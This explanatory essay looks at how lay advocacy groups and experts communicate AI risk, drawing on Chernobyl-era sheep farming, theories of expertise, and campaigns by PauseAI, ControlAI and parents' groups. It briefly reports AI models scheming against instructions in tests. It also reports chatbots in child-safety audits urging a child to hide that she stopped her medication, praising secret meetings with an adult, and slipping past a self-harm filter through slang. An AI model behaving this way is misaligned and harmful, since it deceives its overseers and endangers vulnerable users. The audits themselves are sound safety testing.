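# How lay advocacy groups and experts work together to communicate AI risk

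## What do lay groups and experts each contribute to communicating a risk?

A lay advocacy group campaigns on a risk in which most of its members are not specialists. Parents' groups, churches, trade unions and volunteer campaigns now warn the public and politicians about artificial intelligence, and they depend on experts for much of what they say. An expert here means someone with recognised specialist knowledge relevant to the risk. For AI, that could be a machine-learning researcher, or equally a psychiatrist who treats teenagers or a lawyer who knows product liability.

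Risk communication is the exchange of information and judgements about a danger between those who study it, those who face it and those who make decisions about it. It often precedes a precautionary step, an action that limits a possible harm before anyone has established how likely or how large the harm is. Examples include a parent keeping a chatbot off a child's phone and a government requiring companies to test a model before they release it.

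Families and fraud victims know some AI harms at first hand. Chatbots can harm children, for instance by encouraging self-harm, and criminals use cloned voices for fraud. Workers may also lose their jobs to automation, and people may misuse AI to attack computer systems or make weapons. Nobody has lived through a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can correct them or switch them off. Some researchers think this could end in human extinction, but the lack of first-hand experience limits what a lay group can add to what experts know about it.

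### The deficit model and its critics

Scientists and officials have often assumed that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks information, and that more information will resolve the disagreement. Sociologists call this the deficit model. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Brian Wynne found that this assumption was behind much of the official worry about public understanding of science in 1980s Britain. He thought it was self-defeating, because an institution that treats doubters as ignorant alienates them further.

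*Improving Risk Communication* (1989), a report by a committee of the National Research Council, was a landmark in this change of view in the United States. "Risk communication" had commonly meant one-way messages from experts to everyone else. The committee redefined it as "an interactive process of exchange of information and opinion". It considered communication successful if the people involved understand the issue better and are satisfied that they know what there is to know. They need not agree with the communicator, since a decision that benefits some citizens can hurt others, however well they understand it. The committee also noted that governments and companies pay for most research, which citizens' groups mostly cannot afford, and that people may reject findings from research that doesn't address their own questions.

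This test is awkward for lay advocacy groups because they usually want a law passed or a precaution taken. By the committee's standard, a campaign that wins its law but leaves its supporters with false beliefs about the risk has failed as risk communication. However, the committee wrote its recommendations for government agencies and large companies, and a campaign has no official duty to be neutral.

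Seven years later, a second committee argued in the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) that explaining the science better would not be enough, because officials had often commissioned the wrong science. Its example was dioxin, a toxic by-product of burning waste. The Environmental Protection Agency had spent $6 million reassessing roughly a billion dollars' worth of research, largely to settle how strongly dioxin causes cancer. A town deciding about an incinerator also wants to know about the other chemicals, property values, and whether it is fair to put one more toxic site there. In East Liverpool, Ohio, officials ran test burns at a hazardous-waste incinerator to reduce the uncertainty, and the controversy grew. Some neighbours feared that by the time the results came in, too much would have been spent on the plant for any government to refuse it, a concern that measuring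 emissions could not address. The committee recommended an "analytic-deliberative process", in which affected people help to choose the questions as well as hear the answers.

The deficit model is not always wrong. The 1996 committee pointed out that most people trust the regulators of air travel and medicines without understanding either. Sometimes people do lack a relevant fact. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) mentions a protester who thought genetically modified crops would be radioactive because their developers had used radioactive markers. Explaining some basic science would correct that mistake, but it would not have helped the neighbours in East Liverpool.

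### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

Wynne built his own case on interviews with hill farmers in the Lake District, in north-west England. In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the British uplands. Scientists and ministers dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June, the government abruptly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas and promised the ban would last three weeks.

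Nisbet (2026) explains the reasoning behind the forecast in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. Lambs excrete caesium quickly enough that its concentration in their meat halves about every 12 days. The agriculture ministry had found lamb at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), against a limit of 1,000. At that rate, the concentration would fall below the limit in about a week and to about 450 becquerels per kilogram in three weeks, if the lamb took in no more caesium.

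But the lambs did take in more caesium. The scientists had based their model on clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot absorb it. The fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass keeps absorbing it through the roots and the lambs keep eating it. In July the ministry extended the ban indefinitely. The restrictions initially covered about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, by Nisbet's count (Wynne gives over 4,000 farms). The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012, after 26 years.

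Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known about the error in the soil chemistry, and had warned a government whose advisers thought like physicists and ignored them. The farmers had not discovered the error, but they knew how the land varied, even within one farm, and how sheep live on it. The scientists advised them to hold on to their lambs until the caesium levels fell. Farmers who did so found the levels still high, and then lost compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period. Officials suggested keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley pasture, but hill farms have very little valley grass. One farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days", which would also damage the next year's breeding. Another official talked of feeding the sheep straw, but a farmer told the interviewers that no sheep would look at it.

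The scientists also tested bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, by spreading it at different concentrations on fenced plots of fell and comparing the sheep kept on each. The farmers had warned that sheep used to roaming open fell would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the results. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

Farmers lost trust in the experts for several reasons. The experts had spoken with complete certainty, been wrong, and not admitted it. Farmers who helped with the radiation checks also saw how unreliable the readings could be. One recalled that 13 or 14 sheep failed, but only three did when the tester tried again. And the most persistent contamination lay close to Sellafield, a nuclear complex where a reactor had caught fire in 1957 and the authorities had hidden much of what happened. Many farmers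 suspected that their caesium came from there. Scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes showed it came from Chernobyl, since the ratio was about two to one in Chernobyl's fresh fallout and ten to one in Sellafield's older material. When Wynne's team asked farmers why they did not believe this, they talked about 1957, and the interviewers took a while to realize that this was their reason. Officials later conceded that only about half the caesium came from Chernobyl, with old weapons tests and the 1957 fire among the other sources.

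Wynne drew from this case several criteria by which lay people judge experts, including whether their predictions work, whether they take account of what others know, whether they admit mistakes, and whom they work for. He also argued that trust depends on people's sense of who they are, and that the scientists had threatened the farmers' identity as skilled specialists. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, doubts that the episode needed so much theory. The criteria do not depend on that theory, because they rest on a failed forecast and an abandoned experiment as well as on what farmers told interviewers. However, one community with a highly specialised trade is limited evidence for claims about the public in general.

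Relations partly recovered. Nisbet, a radiation-protection scientist who studied alternatives to the restrictions in the 1990s, credits a nearby research institute whose staff spoke plainly about what they did not know, and the decision to let farmers help with measurements and discuss the results. Farmers never came to trust central government. Her account also complicates the case for participation, because for about two decades the farmers and other interested parties preferred to keep testing every sheep. The restrictions ended after experts recalculated the risk as the dose a consumer would receive. They found that people who ate the most affected lamb would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, compared with a usual reference level of 1.

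### Who counts as an expert?

Many writers call the farmers' knowledge lay expertise, meaning knowledge relevant to a risk that people without formal credentials gain from experience or by teaching themselves the science. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, consider the phrase a contradiction and regard the farmers as experts without certificates. They stress that such experts form small groups with special experience, so the case does not justify treating everyone's opinion on a technical question as equal.

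Their own scheme distinguishes two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is enough knowledge to do the science or add to it. Interactional expertise is enough knowledge to discuss the science competently with the people who do it. The farmers had contributory expertise in the ecology of hill sheep, but the ministry's scientists lacked the interactional expertise to take in what the farmers knew.

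Interactional expertise is harder to acquire than it sounds. Harry Collins, a sociologist, spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, about whether the team was ready to build it. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level the 4-kilometre machines needed, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", an optical arrangement that the big machines required. It had not, so the big machines might have noise that the prototype could not have revealed. Barish granted this, though he considered it a routine engineering matter. Collins and Evans's *Expertise revisited I* (2016) uses the exchange to test whether readers can work out Collins's question before they see it.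 Those who cannot learn that a clear explanation can make people feel they understand a subject when they do not. Collins eventually passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a blind test of written answers, but only after nearly a decade of deep immersion, and the test excluded mathematical questions. He passed again with eight technical questions in *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics*.

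Consider a campaigner who has read twenty papers on AI safety and is about to brief a politician. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the pair's scheme, has a name for this level, "primary source knowledge", and a warning attached: someone who knows a field from its literature may not know what matters to the people in it. The campaigner can report a finding accurately. The trouble starts with the follow-up, when the politician asks whether other researchers accept the result or whether it still holds for newer models. The honest course is to bring someone who can answer, or to promise an answer later. A group does not need to train all its members to that standard. Collins and Evans argue that only one side has to speak the other's language, and that the farmers might have done better with a mediator, such as a Greenpeace scientist, to put their objections in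 terms the ministry recognised. (American AIDS activists learned the language of clinical trials themselves.)

Lay advocates need no expertise for the political half of the briefing. Collins and colleagues separate the technical phase of a decision, where only people with relevant knowledge should have a say, from the political phase, where having a stake is enough. A campaigner may tell a minister, as a citizen, that no company should take a one-in-a-hundred chance with other people's lives, but whether the chance is one in a hundred is a technical question. On this view, politicians may overrule the experts, but nobody may misreport what the experts think, either by claiming a consensus that does not exist or by presenting a settled question as disputed. Thabo Mbeki did the latter as president of South Africa, when he justified withholding HIV drugs by pointing to a scientific dispute that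 had already ended.

*On interactional expertise*, a philosophical critique of Collins, objects that interactional expertise loses much of its value as a category because it puts activists, journalists and sociologists on one level. Wynne (2008) complained that Collins and Evans had misread him, and asked whether such disputes are about knowledge at all, or about people's concerns and what the issue means to them. Collins and Evans can reply that the political phase has room for these, but that works only if somebody keeps the technical phase from settling the question first, as the neighbours in East Liverpool feared it would.

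### What each side supplies, and what it risks

Experts supply evidence and give people a reason to believe it. They also catch errors before an opponent does, which may be their most useful service to a volunteer group with no research staff. But they put their own credibility at risk. The 1989 committee's list of things that damage a source's credibility included advocating positions that a careful reading of the facts doesn't support and being contradicted by other credible sources. An expert who endorses a campaign may have no control over what it publishes next. Experts may also be tempted to speak outside their field, where Collins and Evans hold that scientists have no more authority than any other citizen. By that standard, a computer scientist whom a union invites to forecast unemployment would have no special authority on the question.

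Lay groups can reach people in congregations, in workplaces and at school gates, where few researchers go. They also have local trust. In Cumbria, farmers sought advice on the restrictions from union officials and auctioneers they knew personally. Members may have experienced the harm, as with the parent of a child who confided in a chatbot. Lay groups can also apply pressure. The farmers' union won compensation for the fall in the price of marked sheep, which soil scientists would not have done for them.

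Lay groups mostly risk becoming dependent on their experts. A group that cannot check its experts inherits their mistakes, and its members will remember who passed the message on. The three-week forecast is a warning to any local campaign that repeats a confident date for superintelligence. Groups can also present a moral conviction as a technical finding. Collins and colleagues cite the campaign that stopped the sinking of the Brent Spar oil installation in the Atlantic. All parties to the technical debate eventually agreed that disposal at sea would have done less ecological damage. Keeping the sea free of industrial waste was a legitimate political aim, and the campaigners could have said it was theirs.

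### Why AI is a hard case

Collins and Evans use the term "core-set" for the few people whose own work bears directly on a scientific controversy. Outsiders hear simplified versions of the science and become certain sooner than the core-set does. The public expects experts to agree, so problems arise when people see the core-set still arguing. Politicians have to act before the disagreement is resolved.

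The debate over loss of control is in roughly that condition. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the methods behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and LeCun has dismissed the idea. A lay group can therefore find an eminent scientist to support whichever view it already holds. It is also unclear who belongs in the core-set. As a reviewer for American Scientist noted, Collins based his picture of expertise on his long study of gravitational-wave physics, where anyone can see who runs the experiments. The engineers who train the largest models know those systems best, but that does not make them authorities on teenage mental health or the labour market, and it is debatable how far their knowledge applies to machines that do not exist yet.

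Many of the people who know the most advanced AI systems work for the companies that sell them. Collins and colleagues accept that outsiders may discount a scientist's claims when they learn that the tobacco or oil industry pays for the work. With AI, it is harder to tell which way an employee's interests might bias their claims. An employee who calls a product safe has an obvious interest in saying so. One who calls it dangerous seems to be speaking against their own interest, but sceptics reply that the warning advertises the product's power or invites rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Academics and independent evaluators have less to gain from a company's sales, but they usually see less of its systems.

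The Cumbrian farmers could check their experts' claims against their own sheep, and they had a result within three weeks. Parents and workers can similarly check claims about chatbots or jobs against their own experience. A lay group can't test claims about loss of control this way, so it has to rely on Wynne's other criteria: whom the experts work for, whether they have admitted past mistakes, and whether they listen to people outside their field.

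## How do volunteer campaigns on AI use experts?

Nobody has lived through a loss of control over AI, so campaigns about it have to rely on experts for most of their authority. The groups running these campaigns are mostly young, and some of their leaders are specialists.

### The groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, started PauseAI in 2023 on a chat server. It is now a federation of volunteer groups in more than 15 countries, with a small paid staff. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, worked for about ten years in deep learning, the method behind current AI. PauseAI wants a binding international treaty to pause development of the most capable general-purpose systems. About 200 people a month apply to volunteer, but in mid-2026 PauseAI's leaders warned that its funds would run out in October. The organization spent less than $600,000 in its first three years.

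Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, was an AI safety researcher studying for a PhD at Oxford in November 2025, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist. It lobbies for state and federal safeguards, and looks for volunteers who already know something about AI governance to run its local groups for five to ten hours a week.

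ControlAI also dates from 2023, as an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture. It wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Its paid staff brief politicians one at a time, and it holds no demonstrations. Ordinary supporters mostly take part by emailing their representatives through its online tool, so it is closer to a small professional lobby than to a volunteer movement.

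Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026 to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 US presidential election. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, took over in August because the group now needed an experienced organiser. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit their own teams. The group planned to hold presentations on AI risk in towns across the country on 14 November 2026. It accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies but not from founders or top executives, which partly addresses concerns about whom its experts work for.

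Sneha Revanur founded Encode as a teenager in 2020, and the group focuses on legislation. It co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, with the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower transparency law that Encode also co-sponsored.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. According to PauseAI, they left PauseAI because its leaders would not let them break the law in protests. Police arrested three Stop AI protesters in February 2025 after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. The group has been hostile even to experts who share its fears, and in April 2025 a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio. That November, OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices because of threats from someone linked to the group. Stop AI said a senior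 member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague, and that it had alerted the authorities. PauseAI US responded that it had never worked with Stop AI.

### Citing expert statements

PauseAI's *Communication Strategy*, a guide for volunteers, opens with the instruction "Defer to experts". It advises volunteers to show surveys of researchers and mention that the three most cited AI scientists are worried, because human extinction sounds so extreme that people's first reaction is to dismiss it. The guide also forbids rumours and tells volunteers never to say that AI will take over or will reach human level by a given year. But the arguments it recommends are less careful. It has volunteers call AI models "digital brains" and say that nobody can predict what they can do, though many researchers would qualify both claims.

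Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, cites experts before she explains the technology. She is an economist by training and lacks the standing to convince a politician on her own that AI could cause extinction. So she starts with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes handing over the list of signatories, explaining who Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio are, and pointing out the heads of the big AI companies. Some politicians remark that even Bill Gates is on the list.

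Some politicians object that chief executives exaggerate the dangers to attract investment. She calls this a fair concern but replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

The 2023 statement is one sentence long and easy to overstate. ControlAI writes on the home page of its *Superintelligent AI* campaign that top experts say the risk is "on par with nuclear war". The signatories listed AI alongside nuclear war as a global priority, but they could still think that one danger is much greater than the other. They also didn't call for a ban or any other policy, so a politician can't tell from the statement whether Hinton supports a particular bill.

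Claims can also change as volunteers copy them. *Cheat Sheet* (Torres, 2026) provides printouts for citizens about to meet a legislator, compiled from ControlAI's and PauseAI's materials. It attributes its advice to more than 140 "congressional briefings", but those briefings took place in the United Kingdom. Under "Key stats to drop", it lists a 10–25% chance of civilisational catastrophe, which it credits to Anthropic's chief executive. A volunteer who has read only the primary source probably cannot tell the legislator how anyone arrived at that figure.

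### Checking, training and bringing researchers along

Specialist help is easiest to see in legal drafting. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped write ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, which would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain. PauseAI has less help of this kind. Its leaders said in 2026 that if they could raise about $1 million a year, they would hire a policy director to make their demands more rigorous. For now, it relies on shared guidance, approved training material and a rule that local groups pass regional press enquiries to their national team.

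PauseAI trains its volunteers at conferences. The first, in 2025, taught dozens of them campaigning skills and some technical AI governance. About 80 people from 15 countries attended another in Brussels in early 2026. PauseAI's German group has since briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. García Martínez advises people who give such briefings to learn the details thoroughly where listeners will expect it, and elsewhere to say "this isn't my area of expertise". She thinks politicians meet so many confident people that confidence makes them suspicious.

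The other remedy is to bring an expert who can answer questions. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, was the main speaker at PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, which eight members attended. One of them, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the campaigners but told them she needed more public support. In Canada, ControlAI's briefings led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, according to Andrea in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*. The witnesses included ControlAI's own staff and the researchers Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and David Krueger. All three researchers had already warned publicly about extreme risks from AI, so a committee that heard only them would have learned little about why other researchers disagree.

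Campaigners also depend on the work of researchers who never attend their meetings with politicians. In a discussion below PauseAI's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, one campaigner told a technical researcher that these meetings "could not work" without such research to cite. García Martínez uses a 2024 paper by Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, which found that leading models sometimes schemed against their instructions in tests. She shows politicians a video under two minutes long and mentions that The Times covered the findings. Politicians who see only the video will probably not realize how artificial the test conditions were unless the briefer explains them.

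### The letter to Google DeepMind

The best-documented campaign by PauseAI's volunteers was about a broken promise, which lay people can judge more easily than a forecast. Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Paragraph I commits companies to assess the risks of their most advanced models, "including before deploying" them, and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". The companies also promised to report publicly what their models can do. Paragraph VIII commits them to explain "how, if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks.

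Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental" and without a safety report. About three weeks later it published a six-page model card, a document that describes how a company built and tested a model. One AI governance expert called the card "meager" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google later mentioned outside testers without naming them. When journalists asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was one of them, Google did not say.

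PauseAI UK wrote an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and its volunteers asked their own MPs by email to sign it. About 60 parliamentarians had signed when the group published the letter on 29 August 2025. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, from more than ten parties and from both Westminster and the devolved legislatures. They include a former defence secretary and two bishops.

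The signatories accused Google of a "failure to honour" the commitments. They demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and state for each release who tested the model and when. They could make this case by comparing a written promise with what Google had published and when, without understanding how Gemini works. PauseAI UK supplied a background document that made this comparison for each commitment. The letter drew on scientific authority mainly in one passage, which cited Hinton and Bengio as putting the chance of human extinction at 10% or more.

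Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". It also told TIME magazine that Apollo Research and two other firms had tested the model, and that the U.K. AI Security Institute had received it only after the public release. Google had not previously confirmed that. In the answers reported at the time, Google accepted none of the three demands.

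Some people who worry about AI risk thought the letter was unfair. One critic on an AI safety forum pointed out that the promise to report a model's capabilities has no deadline, so a late report does not obviously break it. The critic added that Meta and xAI were far worse at publishing test results, and that a deadline tied to public release could lead companies to rush their tests. The critic also thought most of the danger comes from models that companies use internally before anyone outside sees them.

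Defenders replied that a promise of transparency means little if the company can keep it whenever it likes. They had chosen Google because it was the only leading AI company whose AI work was headquartered in Britain, and because few people knew about its lapse. They thought the letter understated the problem, because Google's answer to TIME showed that the government's testers had not seen the model before the public did. The critic eventually accepted that Google had not fully complied, but doubted that these particular commitments mattered much.

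The complaint is strongest on paragraph VIII, because Google had gone months without saying whether a government body was involved. It is weaker on outside testing before release, because the words "as appropriate" leave that largely to the company. PauseAI UK's letter also discusses only the model card and omits a longer report that Google appears to have published in late June, two months before the letter. A specialist reviewer could have caught that omission, and including the report would have done the campaign little harm.

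### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for politicians with an interest in AI, but found this slow and turned to cold emails. She followed up repeatedly when nobody answered, and asked for introductions to colleagues at the end of each meeting. A briefing lasted about 45 minutes, usually with two staff. It covered the expert statement first, then a simple account of how companies train AI ("grown, not built"), then opinion polls and safety rules in aviation or medicine. She ended by asking the politician to support a public statement.

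By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had signed. She estimated that 80–85% of them were only slightly familiar with AI, mainly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" By February 2026 she had given 140 first briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person, and more than 100 politicians had signed.

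By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed up to ControlAI's campaign, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Just under half of the politicians who had not signed before their meeting did so afterwards, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. About three staff did this work. The analysis compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to sign up 246 parliamentarians. Members of a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI wrote the analysis, as they acknowledge, and ControlAI commented on a draft.

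Even if the counts are right, the conversion rate is weak evidence of how a typical politician would respond, because politicians who accept a meeting with a campaign are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore its emails. A signature is also weak evidence of a better understanding of the issue, which was part of the National Research Council's test of success.

Constituents' emails seem to have contributed less. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures. PauseAI UK's volunteers helped gather about 60 names by the same method, but they were asking politicians to hold a company to its word, which is a smaller step than signing a statement about extinction.

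When García Martínez first showed the statement to MPs and their staff, they told her nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She kept the word because the experts had used it, and concluded that campaigners should not abandon a central message after a few discouraging conversations. Another politician stopped her halfway through a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she has mentioned practical next steps earlier since then. She also warns against adjusting the message for different parties, because politicians compare notes.

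The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues and the campaign grew faster. ControlAI then opened its briefings in Canada, Germany and the United States by saying that dozens of UK lawmakers recognised the risk. Citing these lawmakers is effective, but it adds no new evidence about AI. The British politicians had mostly relied on the 2023 statement, so a Canadian who signs because they signed is indirectly relying on the same experts.

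By August 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the four countries and gained over 30 supporters in Canada. Its US total is more than 100 "members of Congress and staff", but by lgonza's count only 18 of the people it had met there by May were members.

### From signatures to law

In the statement they signed, 125 politicians note the experts' warning, add that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. They do not ask for a ban on superintelligence, so citing them as supporters of one overstates what they signed. ControlAI moved on to prohibition later, once it thought politicians understood the issue.

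Some of them went further. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland who had also signed the DeepMind letter, thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment to a cyber-security bill. This would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

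On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government argue briefly for a new law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government refused, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on 13 November. Bills of this kind very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

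Campaigners who had relied on computer scientists needed a copyright lawyer to answer the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who told a party conference audience that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already. He argued that the country lacked the data centres to build it and that copyright law made it illegal to train the most advanced language models, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a technology lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban.

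They also had much less access to ministers than the companies did. By lgonza's count, between late 2024 and the end of 2025 British ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with companies and others who favour its development, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is lopsided because ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers, but a government with a majority can ignore backbenchers more easily than it can ignore its own ministers.

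The American campaigns can also cite a bill, announced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). No country had a law specifically on superintelligence when Breese surveyed the proposals on 8 October.

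### Experts who left the companies

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and said that AI companies were failing to "act responsibly". He warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Breese credits the resignation with bringing superintelligence to wide public attention in Britain and adding to the pressure on Burnham's government. But reports in those weeks also said that AI agents had attacked government computer systems in Australia, the United States and Canada, so it is hard to say how much of the pressure was due to Coxon.

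By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports, and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. On 8 October, Bengio published the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

Such departures help campaigners answer the charge that warnings about AI are advertising, because someone who gives up a well-paid job has little reason to promote the product. García Martínez was already citing resignations from OpenAI's safety teams in 2025. Robinson's case is particularly useful to campaigners because safety reports are among the main documents outsiders have to rely on. A resignation shows that someone is sincere, but they can still be wrong about how likely extinction is. Many of Coxon's colleagues stayed, though they had access to much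 of the same information.

Former employees can speak more freely, though confidentiality agreements may still restrict them, and their knowledge of unreleased models goes out of date within months. If most safety-minded staff followed Bengio's advice, campaigns would have more experts to call on, but fewer people inside the companies could object to a dangerous decision or report it. Whether that would be worthwhile depends largely on how much influence those employees have now. Bengio evidently thinks they have too little to justify staying, while those who stay may think their replacements would be less careful.

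## How do parents' groups, churches and unions work with specialists on AI?

PauseAI and ControlAI exist to campaign on AI, but most of the parents' groups, churches and unions that lobby on the subject existed before chatbots. Bereaved families have also started organisations. Matthew Raine co-founded one after his 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Raine (2025) told senators that ChatGPT had coached Adam towards suicide for months.

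A parent can't tell from the chatbot messages on one child's phone whether other children get similar ones, whether the messages caused the child's illness, or whether the company broke the law. Parents have taken these questions to product testers, psychologists and lawyers, and their work together on chatbots and children is the best-documented partnership between lay groups and experts on AI.

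### Testing chatbots with children's accounts

Character.AI lets any user design a chatbot "character" and publish it for others to talk to. Many characters imitate celebrities or fictional heroes. In mid-2025 the service was open to anyone aged 13 or over, and that summer ParentsTogether Action, an American parents' organisation, tested it with the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes the method in unusual detail.

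The testers were adults, some on the group's staff and some on contract. They invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened an account for each. Emma, for example, was a lonely 13-year-old with autism and depression. For each child, they chose ten characters that would appeal to such a child and had at least 5,000 interactions with users. They talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age within the first five minutes. They then held conversations of 30 to 60 minutes with the 26 characters that had asked questions and offered ideas of their own.

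In about 50 hours, they logged 669 harmful responses, roughly one every five minutes. They classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, 98 as violence or self-harm, 58 as risks to mental health and 44 as racism or hate speech. A character based on Rey from Star Wars advised Emma to stop taking her prescribed antidepressants and explained how to hide this from her parents. Another character, which presented itself as a therapist, praised her plan to lie to her parents and visit a 19-year-old man she had met online.

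Jenny Radesky, a developmental paediatrician at the University of Michigan, helped draw up the five categories and wrote a commentary on why each kind of response could hurt a child. The group's own testers decided which responses to count. They do not mention a second person rating the same transcripts independently, which is a common check in academic work of this kind. The categories are also broad. "Excessive praise" from an adult character counts as grooming and adds as much to the total as a simulated sexual act. However, the group published the full transcripts, so readers can check the count themselves.

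The testers also steered some of the conversations. The 14-year-old "Amir" suggested sneaking his phone into school, and the character told him where to hide it. Real teenagers say such things, so this is a fair way to test the safeguards, and some of them worked. Filters blocked the most explicit messages, and when Emma tried to type a description of self-harm, the site stopped her and offered a helpline. She then used a slang word for it, and the character (Eeyore, from Winnie-the-Pooh) replied that it sounded nice.

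Common Sense Media, a non-profit known to parents for its age ratings of films and apps, ran similar tests with Brainstorm, a mental-health lab at Stanford's medical school. The two did early research together. Brainstorm then advised on the testing plan and commented on the final report, according to Mashable, so Common Sense was responsible for the result. Torney (2025) told the Senate in *Testimony of Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media* that the testers used accounts modelled on teenagers to test for several kinds of risk, including self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content.

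Their first assessment, in April 2025, covered AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. The testers got round the age limits easily. The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots* (2025) quotes Darja Djordjevic, a Stanford doctor who was surprised at how quickly the conversations became sexually explicit. In Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded*, Nina Vasan, the psychiatrist who founded Brainstorm, concluded that children should not use these products until the safeguards are stronger. A company would find the same recommendation easier to dismiss if it came only from a parents' organisation.

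Common Sense also tested Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram and WhatsApp. When the fictional teenagers in Common Sense's tests made obvious references to suicide, Meta AI gave appropriate help in only about one conversation in five. Later in 2025, Common Sense tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on everyday mental health. By then the companies had improved how their chatbots handled explicit talk of suicide, but Common Sense found that the chatbots still missed warning signs of conditions such as eating disorders, mania and psychosis.

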